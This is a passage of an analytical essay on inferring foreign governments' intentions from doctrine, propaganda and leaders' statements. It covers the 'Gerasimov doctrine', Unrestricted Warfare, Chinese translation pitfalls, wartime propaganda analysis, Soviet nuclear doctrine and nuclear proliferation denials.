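Statutes carry the most authority, but not every sentence in them is binding. "The Secretary shall" creates a duty, while "it is the sense of Congress" only expresses an opinion. A law may also require a report on a weapon without requiring anyone to build it.

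The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09, which requires human judgment, and can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. A foreign government can treat the requirement as current American policy but would be unwise to treat it as a lasting promise. The orders in the January 2026 AI strategy are even easier to reverse, because they were issued in a memo that Hegseth's successor could cancel with one signature.

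The nearest American equivalent of the PLA's secret guidelines is the joint publications. Joint Publication 1 is the "capstone" of American joint doctrine, and Joint Publication 3-0, on joint operations, is the "keystone" of its series. Finkelstein suggests that the 2020 guidelines play the same role in the PLA.

Budget requests rank near the bottom because they bind nobody. They can still be better evidence of intent than a strategy, because an administration that asks for money for one programme usually has to ask for less elsewhere. Once Congress appropriates the money, the request becomes law and ranks much higher.

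### The "Gerasimov doctrine"

In February 2013 a little-read Russian newspaper, the *Military-Industrial Courier*, published an article based on a speech by General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff. Gerasimov wrote that the lines between war and peace were blurring and that non-military means were often more effective than weapons. Robert Coalson, a journalist at Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, translated the article into English, and HuffPost published key portions.

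Mark Galeotti, a scholar of Russian security, posted the translation of Gerasimov's 2013 article on a blog with comments and a catchy title, *The 'Gerasimov Doctrine' and Russian Non-Linear War*. Galeotti warned that this "certainly isn't a doctrine" and that the name was a "placeholder". The post appeared in July 2014, a few months after Russia had seized Crimea using soldiers without insignia, when Western readers were looking for the plan behind the seizure.

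Many Western observers thought the "Gerasimov doctrine" was an actual Russian doctrine. In Berlin Policy Journal's *The Gerasimov Doctrine*, Galeotti recalls that the *Financial Times* profiled "the general with a doctrine for Russia" and that *Politico* warned readers about Russia's "new chaos theory of political warfare". In *The view from the Kremlin*, a book chapter, Galeotti adds that US senator Chris Coons and a US Army handbook also used the term. Galeotti (2018) disowned the term in *Foreign Policy*, expressing "immense chagrin" at having created it.

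Applying the procedure for grading sources would have caught the mistake of misreading Gerasimov's article. His post was as senior as a soldier's can be, but nearly everything else about the article suggested that it wasn't a war plan. Galeotti thinks Gerasimov probably didn't write the speech it was based on. The speech was mainly about what Russian officers believed America had done to governments in the Arab Spring. It was also a bid for funds. The Kremlin had become more worried about uprisings than invasions, and Gerasimov was trying to persuade it that uprisings were also a military threat and that the army could counter them if it had the money.

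Kofman writes in *Russia's armed forces under Gerasimov, the man without a doctrine* that a chief of staff does not set a country's political strategy, and that armies plan for many unlikely contingencies. Kofman also looked at what Russia had bought since 2011, which included close to 500 tactical aircraft, more than 600 helicopters and 13 brigades of Iskander missiles. A state that expected to win mainly by subversion would have had little need for them.

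The misreading is plausible because Russian military writers have long discussed their own offensive ideas by attributing them to the enemy, so an article about American subversion could have been a disguised Russian plan. Galeotti acknowledges the habit but doubts that it explains this article, partly because Russian officers also described such methods as American in private. A better reason for doubt is that the army would have had to train and equip itself for a real doctrine, and those preparations are difficult to hide.

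Galeotti was right about the article, but Russia's intentions were still hard to read, because a state can go to war without announcing it in a doctrine. In the *Berlin Policy Journal* essay, published before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Galeotti described the Kremlin as "fundamentally risk-averse", with "no signs of further territorial ambition".

The label also distracted people from better evidence. Kofman complains that Western readers ignored Gerasimov's later articles and speeches. One of these was a March 2019 speech. Stefanovich (2019) considers even the version adapted for the public crucial for understanding how Gerasimov and his team saw present and future conflict.

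### *Unrestricted Warfare*

*Unrestricted Warfare*, published in February 1999, had much less senior authors. Qiao Liang and Wang Xiangsui were senior colonels in the Chinese air force, and they argued that a weaker country could combine military force with finance, information, the media and other means.

A later English edition of *Unrestricted Warfare* added the subtitle "China's Master Plan to Destroy America" and a cover showing the burning World Trade Center. Neither came from the two colonels who wrote the book, which was published more than two years before the attacks of September 2001. Fandom, a site of volunteer-written encyclopedias, traces the additions to a previously unknown Panamanian publisher. The idea that the book set out China's plans persisted anyway. Nass's review, also titled *Unrestricted Warfare*, covered an edition with that subtitle for an American Marine Corps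 magazine, under the heading "Studying Chinese communist military doctrine".

The book had some signs of official approval. A PLA publishing house released it and official publications reviewed it warmly, which led the American analyst James Perry to infer that parts of the PLA leadership supported it. But the publisher was the PLA Literature and Arts Publishing House, which does not issue the army's war plans, and Qiao and Wang were political officers. The warm reviews show that some powerful people liked the book, but not that anyone had adopted it.

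The book's content does not fit a master plan either. Qiao and Wang warn, "Do not pursue objectives which are unrestricted in time and space." *Peaceful Rise through Unrestricted Warfare* (2010) emphasizes this limit and places their book closer to grand strategy, the coordination of all a state's resources, than to total war. In the paper *Unrestricted Warfare*, Van Messel, a US Marine major, finds that the book is a collection of methods as old as war, and neither a revolution in military thought nor a doctrine that anyone could execute.

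Ignoring the book would be a mistake, as *Peaceful Rise through Unrestricted Warfare* also warns. The book is decent evidence that two Chinese officers were thinking hard about how to fight a stronger opponent, and that the PLA was willing to let them publish their ideas.

### Traps in translation

The word "doctrine" can mislead in English translations of both Russian and Chinese texts. In Russian it is a technical term for a foundational strategy document, as Galeotti explains in an article that Automatic Ballpoint's *There is no 'new way of war'* (2018) excerpts. The PLA, according to Finkelstein, has no single term for doctrine and writes instead of operations regulations (作战条令), operational methods (战法) and operations laws (作战法规). When China's defence ministry introduced the joint guidelines of 2020 to foreigners, its English transcript placed them in a "combat doctrine system", but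 an officer writing in Chinese had called it a system of "operations regulations". The word "doctrine" in an English version of a Chinese text may therefore be a translator's choice.

智能化, the Chinese word translated as "intelligentization", combines 智能, which means "intelligent" or "smart" (as in the Chinese word for a smartphone), with 化, which works like the English "-ization". Wuthnow explains that in military writing it covers robotics, nanotechnology, biotechnology, hypersonic weapons, unmanned systems and big data as well as AI. A unit that reports progress in 智能化 may therefore have new drones but little or no machine learning, and a budget under that heading can't be read as spending on AI alone.

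通用人工智能 has two very different meanings. It is the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most mental work. But 通用 also means "general-purpose", so the term can describe an ordinary large language model that handles many tasks. If a ministry announces support for 通用人工智能 in the armed forces, one translator may report a military programme to build human-level AI, and another a plan to buy chatbots. Only the context can show which meaning is intended, for example, whether the document goes on to discuss office software or machines that surpass people.

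Translators usually render *weishe* (威慑) as "deterrence", which can make Chinese aims sound more defensive than they are. *Understanding Weishe* (2025) suggests that "coercion" may be closer, because the term also covers compellence, or forcing an opponent to do something. When Xi calls for a stronger strategic *weishe* system, translating the term as "deterrence" leaves out compellence.

The Chinese word 要 can mean "want to", "will", "should" or "must". In a speech by Xi it is usually an instruction, but in an officer's essay it is usually advice, so a translator who writes "will" in both cases makes the essay look like a plan. Changes in wording can also be deliberate. The phrase in the strategic guidelines changed from local wars "under informatized conditions" in 2004 to "informatized local wars" in 2015. Burke and colleagues see this as a real shift from treating information as a condition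 that the PLA must cope with to treating it as a means of winning. An English summary could easily treat the two phrases as the same.

### When an essay is ahead of policy

Analysts who rank texts by authority can miss new ideas, which often appear first in texts with little authority. In 2007 the Academy of Military Science published *Long-Distance Operations*, in which a PLA strategist criticised the PLA's equipment and methods and called for forces that could fight far from home. A study from the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute found that many of the capabilities and concepts in the book later became PLA doctrine or appeared in weapons programmes. An analyst who had dismissed the book as one officer's opinion would have missed an early description of how the PLA would change.

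In 2004 Colonel Vladimir Kvachkov, a Russian special forces officer later convicted of plotting a coup, proposed a formal distinction between war with armed force and war by non-military means. The official line remained that war meant armed force, but Galeotti believes that a similar distinction has come to dominate Russian strategy.

These cases show that an unofficial text can foreshadow policy, but not how often one does. If 100 officers publish proposals and the PLA adopts ten, those ten will look prescient in hindsight, but a reader who had believed all 100 at the time would have been wrong about 90. *Long-Distance Operations* also deserved more attention than most such texts because its publisher helps write doctrine. The institute's director, Douglas Lovelace, recommended comparing such books with the PLA's exercises and training to see which ideas it was putting into practice.

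Another method is to watch whether an idea moves into more authoritative sources. Wuthnow notes that PLA analysts had studied intelligentization for years before it began to appear in authoritative teaching materials. A current candidate is "dissipative warfare" (耗散战), a theory of victory that emphasises disorder in the enemy's forces over the destruction of equipment. PLA Daily discussed it in 2023, 2025 and March 2026, and Tang thinks it deserves significant attention, but for now it is only a theory discussed in a newspaper. Its appearance in the next National Defense University textbook would be a reason to take it more seriously, and evidence that troops were training for it would be a stronger reason.

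## How analysts weighed words against weapons in Germany and the Soviet Union

Analysts seldom find out whether they read a foreign government correctly, because the relevant records usually stay secret for decades. Nazi Germany is an exception because the Allies captured German documents in 1945, which let researchers compare what American analysts had inferred from wartime propaganda with what German leaders had thought and planned. The Soviet Union is a harder case because much of the evidence about what its leaders believed comes from interviews with retired officers and officials.

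### Scoring inferences from Nazi propaganda

The American analysts worked for the Foreign Broadcast Intelligence Service, a wartime office of the Federal Communications Commission. The service later moved to the CIA. *FBIS Against the Axis*, the CIA's history of the service's early years, describes many of the analysts as first-rate academics. Hans Speier, who led the work on Germany, was a German émigré who had already studied Nazi war propaganda.

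At first the analysts tried to be scientific by counting words and themes. The CIA's *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), an internal memo on the history of the work, recounts that they soon began to see patterns without counting and dropped an elaborate coding system that a Harvard psychologist had helped design. Speier had them sort commentaries by level of authority, much as analysts of Chinese texts do now.

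They then reasoned backwards from the broadcast to the policy behind it. Alexander George, one of the wartime analysts, later set out the chain of causes that they had in mind:

situation → leaders' estimates → expectations → policy → propaganda goal → technique → broadcast

The analyst hears only the last item in the sequence and has to infer the earlier ones. Harold Graves, the service's senior administrator, explained this to Congress in 1944 with a story about a boy who has been in a fight. When his parents ask who won, he answers that the other boy didn't fight fair, and they know that he lost. In the same way, a burst of German radio stories about enemy atrocities could mean that the war was going badly for Germany, whether or not the stories were true. Analysts had to compare the broadcasts with how German radio had behaved after earlier defeats, so they needed long memories and good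 files.

In *Propaganda Analysis* (1959), Alexander L. George compared the analysts' inferences with captured documents, particularly the diaries of Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister. According to the 1988 CIA memo, 81% of the inferences were accurate. *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, a review of the book from the CIA's files, shows that this percentage covers only the inferences George could score.

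This is probably the best evidence that careful reading of a hostile government's words can work, but the 81% figure should be discounted somewhat. George was scoring the work of his own former office. If only half of the inferences could be checked against the records, for example, and the analysts were right about half of the rest, their overall accuracy would have been about 66%. The percentage also depends on how hard the questions were. An analyst could have had a perfect record by predicting every week that Germany would not invade Spain, without helping anyone. Goebbels's diaries are also a better guide to the purposes of the propaganda than to Hitler's military decisions, so the analysts may have scored best on questions that mattered less to generals.

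### Promises of retaliation

German propagandists spent months promising revenge for the bombing of German cities. According to the CIA review, British analysts assumed that the propagandists would not deliberately mislead the German people about something so important, and concluded that Germany really had some kind of new weapon. They also assumed that Goebbels would not promise retaliation more than three months before he could deliver it. They therefore judged that German leaders in late 1943 expected to use the weapon between mid-January and mid-April 1944.

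The weapon proved real when the first V-1 flying bombs reached London in mid-June 1944. In July, Goebbels (1944) boasted in *The Question of Revenge* that they had struck the English public with "paralyzing fear". The attack came about two months after the end of the period British analysts had estimated. This does not quite make their estimate wrong, because they were estimating what German leaders expected. Weapons programmes often run late, and Allied bombing of the launch sites had delayed this one.

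The inference worked because Goebbels was addressing Germans as well as the British. A false promise of revenge would have done him no harm with the British, but it would have disappointed Germans who longed for revenge. His promises therefore partly resembled the tied-hands signals described earlier, although he was not trying to prove anything to the enemy.

Some British officials read the same propaganda more sceptically. A wartime paper on the site History Commons points out that German propagandists had talked of a "secret weapon" throughout the war, so the return of such talk when Germany was doing badly was "not by itself significant of German intentions". The sceptics were right about vague talk of secret weapons. Its likelihood ratio was close to 1, because Germany had talked this way both with and without a weapon to match. The analysts relied on a more specific claim, a promise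 to the German public that Goebbels would soon have to keep.

An air intelligence report in the document collection GHDI shows that the Allies already vaguely knew of German long-range rocket projects, so the British did not depend on propaganda alone. The propaganda mainly helped the British judge how confident German leaders were and how soon those leaders expected to strike. American analysts did less well than the British on the same problem.

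### Silence before a landing

They also did badly before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942. Allied commanders wanted to know whether Germany expected an attack there, and German propaganda might have revealed some concern. But according to the CIA review, nobody had told the American analysts to look for such concern, although their British colleagues had been briefed to do so. The Americans kept searching German broadcasts for worries about an invasion across the English Channel or in northern Europe.

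The failure had more to do with Allied secrecy than with the method. Analysts who don't know which question matters will probably not answer it, but each analyst who learns of a planned invasion might leak it. Army monitors had clearer instructions before the landings in Italy, when they listened for any hint that Germany knew what was coming. They heard none, according to *Propanal* (Terrazas, 2021), a US Army thesis on the history of propaganda analysis. Terrazas does not treat this as proof that the Germans were ignorant. A government that has discovered an enemy's plan has good reason not to mention it on the radio.

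Silence is an even bigger problem when the analyst is trying to foresee an attack. *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (George 1955) deals mainly with an opponent's "initiatives", and the 1959 book returns to the difficulty. Leaders who plan a major action usually want to prepare their public for it, but they may skip this to keep the advantage of surprise. Their propaganda then contains no warning. George thought analysts could still help afterwards by working out what the attacker hoped to achieve.

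### The same method on communist governments

After the war the service turned to communist broadcasts and newspapers. On 1 November 1950, about two weeks after Chinese troops had begun entering North Korea, its analysts inferred that at least 100,000 were there, and possibly several times as many. Terrazas reports that they based this solely on an unusually intense Chinese propaganda campaign, while other intelligence offices were reporting 18,000 "volunteers". The propaganda analysts' estimate was much closer to the true number. China had already decided to intervene, so they were judging the size of a commitment for which its government was preparing its people, rather than predicting the decision itself.

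The CIA's Office of Current Intelligence still distrusted such reasoning. It wanted propaganda analysts to describe only the content and direction of propaganda, and called conclusions that went further "dangerous" and "hazardous". This was partly a quarrel between offices, but the critics had reason to doubt some of the evidence. For example, one internal assessment concluded only in hindsight that the method would have predicted Yugoslavia's break with the Soviet bloc several weeks in advance.

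Two Chinese examples in the 1988 CIA memo show what the files were for. In 1971 the Chinese foreign ministry issued its 496th "serious warning" about American aircraft in Chinese airspace. The previous 495 had led to no retaliation, so an analyst could reasonably put the risk of retaliation after this one below 1%, if nothing else had changed. The warnings China gave Vietnam in December 1978, two months before invading, sounded less unusual to an outsider, but the files showed that they contained threats China had not used since its 1962 war with India.

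A single precedent is weak evidence, and the memo describes the 1978 case with hindsight, but the contrast with North Africa is still useful. China wanted Vietnam to hear its warnings and change its behaviour, so it had a reason to speak before acting. A government that depends on surprise has a reason to stay quiet. Before relying heavily on a threat or the lack of one, an analyst therefore has to ask whether the government would gain from giving a warning.

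The memo also draws on the psychologist Leon Festinger to explain why propaganda reveals so much when its makers know that enemies are listening. Festinger argued that people are uncomfortable when their words and actions conflict. A more practical reason is that a government needs to tell its own officials what to do. Myron Rush, another of the service's analysts, argued that Soviet leaders did this through "esoteric communications", texts whose full meaning only part of the audience could understand. Filling these texts with falsehoods to confuse foreigners would also have confused the leaders' own officials.

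This method assumes that the leadership controls the press. By 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of *glasnost*, or openness, allowed more disagreement in Soviet newspapers, so an unusual article no longer necessarily meant that policy was changing. The method therefore works better for PLA Daily than for the American press.

### What Soviet books taught about nuclear war

The Soviet armed forces wrote openly about how they would fight a nuclear war. The best-known text was *Military Strategy*, which a team of officers under Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky published in 1962 and revised twice that decade. The officers expected a new world war to turn nuclear very quickly and thought its first hours and days might decide it. They wrote that Soviet forces had to be ready to frustrate a surprise attack, survive what got through, and then defeat the enemy with every branch of the armed forces. They expected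 terrible losses but wrote that the socialist side would win.

Many American strategists, by contrast, believed that nuclear weapons were useful mainly for preventing war, because each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. On that view, a book about winning a nuclear war was either a bluff or a sign that its writers meant to fight one.

Soviet writers disagreed about whether nuclear war could still serve as an instrument of policy. In 1965 General Nikolai Talensky called that idea a dangerous illusion. Another officer, Yevgeny Rybkin, rebuked him in a military journal, partly because such views might weaken soldiers' will to fight. The exchange gave later readers evidence for both sides, since it showed that at least one general thought victory in a nuclear war meaningless and that the military press challenged this view.

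### Pipes, Team B and Garthoff

In 1976 CIA director George H. W. Bush agreed to let panels of outsiders examine the same secret intelligence as the agency's analysts and write competing estimates. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired the panel on Soviet strategic objectives, which became known as Team B.

Team B mainly objected to the CIA's method. It accused the agency of relying on "hard" data, such as satellite photographs of missiles, and then explaining the missiles as an American would, while neglecting the large "soft" record of what Soviet leaders and officers wrote about war. Team B believed those writings and concluded that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and wanted superiority so that it could get its way without fighting one.

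Pipes made the argument publicly in *Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War*, a 1977 article in the magazine *Commentary*. He argued that Soviet officers followed the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz in treating war as a continuation of politics, and saw no reason why nuclear weapons should change that. He found five connected elements in their doctrine: striking before the enemy could, having more weapons, aiming at the enemy's forces, using all branches of the armed forces together, and defending the home population. He also thought that a country that had lost 20 million people in the Second World War might judge the losses of a nuclear war differently from how the United States would.

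The argument had strengths. The texts were consistent over many years, and the Soviet Union was buying large, accurate missiles and building shelters, which fitted the doctrine in those texts. Pipes was also right that American analysts tended to assume that Soviet officers privately agreed with them.

Team B was weakest when it inferred what leaders wanted from what officers taught. It also tended to read missing evidence as a sign of concealment. When it found no Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, it suggested that one might be in service anyway. The panel had set out to correct the CIA's neglect of what the Soviets said, but its reliance on those statements inflated some of its weapons estimates. It expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the Soviet Union had built fewer than half that number.

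Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst who had taken part in the arms control talks of 1969–72, replied in *Mutual Deterrence and Strategic Arms Limitation in Soviet Policy* (1978). He read many of the same kinds of text but gave more weight to *Military Thought*, a journal that the Soviet General Staff restricted to officers. He found writers there who accepted by the late 1960s that each side could destroy the other, whoever struck first. These writers had less reason than Soviet diplomats to reassure foreigners, who were not supposed to read the journal.

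Garthoff also explained why the same officers kept writing about victory. Soviet doctrine had a political side, which covered whether and why to go to war, and a military-technical side, which covered how to fight if war came. Officers worked mainly on the second. They could hardly train soldiers for a war they said nobody could win, and Marxist ideology made it awkward to admit that capitalism might end history by destroying the world. An army could therefore prepare to win a nuclear war while its government tried hard to avoid one.

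Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, told a party congress in 1981 that it was "dangerous madness" to expect to win a nuclear war. His statement was weak evidence of what Soviet leaders believed, because a leader who hoped to lull the West would have said the same. Pipes and Garthoff debated the question again in *Strategic Review* in 1982, without agreeing. Each could produce genuine Soviet quotations, so more of the same kind were unlikely to end the argument.

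### What the Soviet side said afterwards

Around the time of the Soviet collapse, researchers from BDM, a Pentagon contractor, began interviewing former Soviet officials about Soviet intentions. Their 1995 study, *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985*, reproduces testimony from seven American officials and 21 people on the Soviet side, including generals, weapons designers and party officials. Burr and Savranskaya published and summarised the study in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009).

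The interviews support Garthoff on the most important point. A Defence Ministry study in 1968 found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first, and the General Staff concluded in 1981 that using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic. According to the interviews, no one in the leadership believed the official ideological claim that the country could survive a nuclear war. One general recalled a 1972 exercise in which briefers told the leaders that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85% of industry. When Brezhnev had to press a button, he trembled and asked the defence minister to confirm that it was only an exercise.

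But official doctrine still allowed for victory, and it affected what the armed forces did. The General Staff thought nuclear weapons had little use on a European battlefield. Its models predicted that using a fifth of the weapons in the region would cause an ecological disaster and make military operations impossible. The Kremlin ordered war plans for tactical nuclear weapons anyway, but the officers never produced detailed ones. They put more effort into conventional forces, which they thought could win in Europe.

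| Question | Soviet military writing | The BDM interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Could anyone win a nuclear war? | Yes, the socialist side | No, and the leaders knew it |
| Could a nuclear war stay limited? | Very unlikely | Not for long |
| Who would start it? | The West | The West, and nearly all those interviewed thought America was preparing a first strike |
| Might Soviet forces strike first if an attack seemed imminent? | Strong hints, though official doctrine never included it | Yes, this remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980 |

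BDM's researchers concluded that American analysts had tended to overestimate Soviet aggressiveness. But they thought American officials had underrated the chance of pre-emption, which means striking an enemy who is already preparing to strike. Soviet leaders who would never have started a nuclear war unprovoked might still have fired first if they believed American missiles were about to launch. An American president who assumed they were too frightened to do so could have provoked such an attack in a crisis. Pipes deserves some credit for taking the passages on pre-emption seriously.

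The study also shows that weapons were easy to misread. American analysts saw the Soviet Union build far more missiles than it seemed to need and inferred aggressive aims. According to the interviews, the missile industry caused much of the excess. Its chiefs dominated decisions as Brezhnev's health failed, delivered more weapons than the armed forces asked for, and objected to cuts because they would cause unemployment. If that is right, the spending was a real sunk cost but a poor guide to what the leaders wanted, because it partly reflected who was strong enough to get contracts.

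Soviet officers made a similar mistake about America. They saw in satellite photographs that American missile silos stood close together with relatively poor protection, and concluded that the missiles must be for a first strike, since they might not survive a Soviet one. (They were not entirely wrong to worry. American nuclear war plans of the early 1960s did include an option for pre-emption.)

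Andrew Marshall, who had sponsored the study as head of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, was not fully satisfied with it. He noted that its director had left BDM before finishing the report, and he was not persuaded that industrialists had played so large a part in deciding the size of Soviet forces. Much of the argument that the build-up was less threatening than it looked depends on the claim about industrialists' influence.

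The testimony may also be unreliable because the witnesses were recalling events from up to 25 years earlier, and because former officers of a defeated state may prefer to remember themselves as frightened rather than aggressive. One general, Andrian Danilevich, gave about a third of the testimony. The witnesses also contradicted each other on facts, such as whether the Soviet Union had an automatic system for launching its missiles after an attack. Danilevich said that it had stopped developing one, while several others said that it had deployed one for use in crises.

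Even so, the central finding looks sound. Burr and Savranskaya point to a later meeting of retired officers in Stockholm that supports it, and the studies of 1968 and 1981 were internal and not meant for foreigners to see. Leaders who had listened to such briefings would also plausibly have little faith in victory. The finding about industry rests on weaker evidence, because some of the witnesses had competed with industry for influence and money.

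### What leaders and agencies pay attention to

Pipes and the CIA had disagreed about both which evidence to trust and what it meant. Yarhi-Milo studied this choice of evidence in the paper *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) and the book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014). She examined how Neville Chamberlain's government assessed Nazi Germany in the 1930s, how Jimmy Carter's assessed the Soviet Union as relations collapsed, and how Ronald Reagan's assessed it as the Cold War ended. She drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, as well as interviews.

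She compared several explanations. On the "capabilities thesis", observers judge an adversary's aims from changes in its military strength. On the "behaviour thesis", they look at costly actions such as signing a binding treaty or invading a neighbour. The book adds a "strategic military doctrine thesis", in which they ask whether the adversary's doctrine is offensive or defensive. Her own "selective attention thesis" is that different observers notice different things. Intelligence agencies rely on what they know best, usually the adversary's inventory of weapons. Political leaders rely on their existing beliefs and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting the other side's leaders.

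Yarhi-Milo found that the selective attention thesis fitted the three cases best. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who would keep his word, although Germany had been rearming rapidly for years. Reagan came to trust Gorbachev partly through their summits. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saw the same Soviet concessions but remained suspicious.

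President Carter's advisers drew different conclusions from the same Soviet actions. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, had long seen Soviet interventions in Africa as part of an expansionist pattern, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance was more inclined to treat them as local opportunism. In June 1979 the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty, which limited each side to 2,250 missiles and bombers, and six months later it invaded Afghanistan. Carter moved towards Brzezinski's view and said the invasion had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything before it. Meanwhile the intelligence agencies concentrated on Soviet forces, which would soon be able to destroy about four-fifths of America's Minuteman missile silos.

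In effect, Brzezinski and Vance disagreed about how often a cautious Soviet Union would have acted the same way. Yarhi-Milo also argues that some leaders don't change their minds even after a costly signal, because the evidence is dull or doesn't fit their theory of the adversary.

Military doctrine had little effect on the leaders she studied, which is not surprising if vividness matters as much as she thinks, since field manuals are rarely vivid. Team B complained that the CIA relied too heavily on counting weapons, which matches her description of intelligence agencies. But Team B's closer attention to texts did not produce a better account of what Soviet leaders believed.

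Yarhi-Milo did not assess whose judgments were right, because that would have required establishing what Nazi and Soviet leaders truly intended at the time, a question she put outside her study. Her results therefore can't show whether weapons or personal meetings are the better guide, even though Chamberlain's impression of Hitler is a famous argument against relying on meetings. All three cases also concern democracies judging dictatorships. It remains unclear whether Chinese leaders choose their evidence about America in the same way, and their archives are closed.

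### Why plans were easier to read than decisions

Soviet writings were a fair guide to how the armed forces would have fought but a poor one to whether the leadership would start a war. One reason is that no army likes to teach defeat, whatever its leaders intend. Suppose, with invented figures, that an army would teach victory 95% of the time if its leaders were eager for war and 90% of the time if they were terrified of it. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so an analyst who began with a 20% estimate that the leadership was eager for war would end at 21% after reading all the writings.

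The same analyst could learn much more about plans from the same library. If an army that planned to pre-empt would stress the need to frustrate an enemy's attack 80% of the time, and one without such plans would do so 20% of the time, the ratio is 4. That would raise the analyst's estimate that the plans included pre-emption from 20% to 50%. An army has to teach its plans to thousands of officers, so armies with different plans have to teach different things. A decision to start a war needs only a few people, who may not make it until the last moment.

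It also matters who is writing. Goebbels helped to run the German state and wrote to prepare Germans for what it was about to do, so his words could reveal policy as it changed from month to month. Soviet strategists wrote about a war that politicians might or might not choose. Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, "categorically prohibited" discussion of pre-emption, according to testimony that Burr and Savranskaya cite, while the defence minister was seeking the means to carry it out. A reader of the military press could have learned what the defence minister wanted without hearing of Kosygin's objection.

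Finally, whether Soviet leaders would have fired first depended partly on what America did. Soviet planners assumed that NATO would prepare its nuclear forces first and that Soviet forces would pre-empt in response. An American analyst could not have learned from any Soviet text how a frightened Politburo would interpret an American alert. To estimate the risk of a Soviet first strike, the analyst would also have needed to know what American forces would be doing at the time and how much of it Soviet satellites and radars could detect.

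## What leaders said while their states sought, hid or gave up nuclear weapons

Leaders' statements about nuclear programmes are easier to check than Soviet writings about a war that never happened. A state that builds a bomb needs reactors or enrichment plants, thousands of staff and usually a test, and most of this becomes known within a few decades. Later evidence shows that some leaders lied, some told part of the truth, and one told the truth although hardly anyone believed him.

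### Mao's paper tiger

In August 1946 Mao Zedong told the American journalist Anna Louise Strong that the atom bomb was a "paper tiger" that American reactionaries used to scare people. In January 1955 he and other party leaders decided to start a Chinese nuclear programme. The two can be reconciled, because Mao was telling his supporters not to fear a weapon that only his enemies had, which left open whether China wanted one. He was plainer in private, telling party officials in April 1956 that China could not do without the bomb if it did not want to be bullied. The party officially published that speech only after his death.

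China was fairly open about wanting nuclear weapons by 1963, when foreign minister Chen Yi said it would build the bomb even if the Chinese had to pawn their trousers. On 16 October 1964, the day of China's first nuclear test, the government repeated Mao's claim that the atom bomb was a paper tiger and promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

The slogan did not fool American analysts, but they misjudged when China would test a bomb. In August 1964 they had satellite photographs of a test site that was nearly ready, but they judged that the test would probably come after the end of the year because they thought China lacked the nuclear material. The slogan could not have helped them, because a weak state facing a nuclear enemy has reason to belittle the bomb whether or not it is building one.

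### India's "peaceful" explosion

India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974 and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The United States and the Soviet Union had both studied using nuclear blasts to dig canals and release natural gas, so the claim was not absurd. It was also hard to refute, because a nuclear device for moving earth works the same way as a bomb. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, one of the scientists who led the work, said that the device was a bomb and that the test was "not all that peaceful".

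Yet India waited 24 years before testing again, and its leaders put off building usable weapons until the late 1980s. Jeffrey Richelson, a historian of intelligence, wrote that "not even the Indian government itself" could say whether India would join the nuclear club. The label was therefore misleading about the device, but it fairly reflected that India had not decided to arm.

In 1998 American analysts made the opposite mistake and discounted a plain statement. India's Bharatiya Janata Party had promised in its election manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". It took office in March and tested in May, which surprised US intelligence. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure, found that officials had assumed the new government would behave as Americans would. A party can lose support by dropping such a promise to voters, so the manifesto was evidence that it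 intended to act, though not of when it would test.

### Pakistan and North Korea

Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then Pakistan's foreign minister, said in 1965 that if India built a bomb, Pakistan would match it even if its people had to eat grass. He started a nuclear weapons programme in 1972, soon after becoming president. Later leaders denied that Pakistan's nuclear work had a military purpose. In 1982 the American envoy Vernon Walters showed General Zia ul-Haq evidence of the weapons programme, and Zia denied everything. Walters reported that Zia either did not know the facts or was "the most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met".

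Zia had a strong motive to lie, because American law made aid to Pakistan depend on its nuclear conduct. The United States also had a motive to tolerate the lie, since it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. From 1985 Congress required the president to certify every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device, and presidents did so until 1990, after the Soviet army had left. Zia also wanted India to be afraid, and in 1987 he told *Time* magazine that Pakistan could build a bomb whenever it wished. Because he still denied that Pakistan had one, he could deter India without losing American aid.

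North Korea's denials were more useful to analysts because one of them was specific enough to check. In 1992, after promising South Korea not to make nuclear weapons, it told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. Samples taken by inspectors indicated that it had done so several times. In February 2005 North Korea announced that it had made nuclear weapons. Some observers suspected a bluff, since a poor and isolated state gains from being feared, but North Korea tested a device in October 2006.

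Alex Bollfrass, a researcher who compared Cold War intelligence estimates of nuclear programmes, notes in Good Authority that Pakistan and North Korea were both open about wanting the bomb, yet US intelligence still underestimated their ability to build one. Leaders' statements may reveal a state's goal but not how close its engineers are to reaching it.

### Iraq's two denials

In a speech in April 1990, Saddam Hussein denied having a nuclear weapons programme and threatened to make fire "eat up half of Israel" if it attacked Iraq. The denial was false. By January 1991 Iraq was within a few years of a nuclear weapon, according to Duelfer's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), part of the report of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the American invasion of 2003. American intelligence agencies had not expected Iraq to have one until the late 1990s, and after the Gulf War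 they were shocked to learn how much they had missed.

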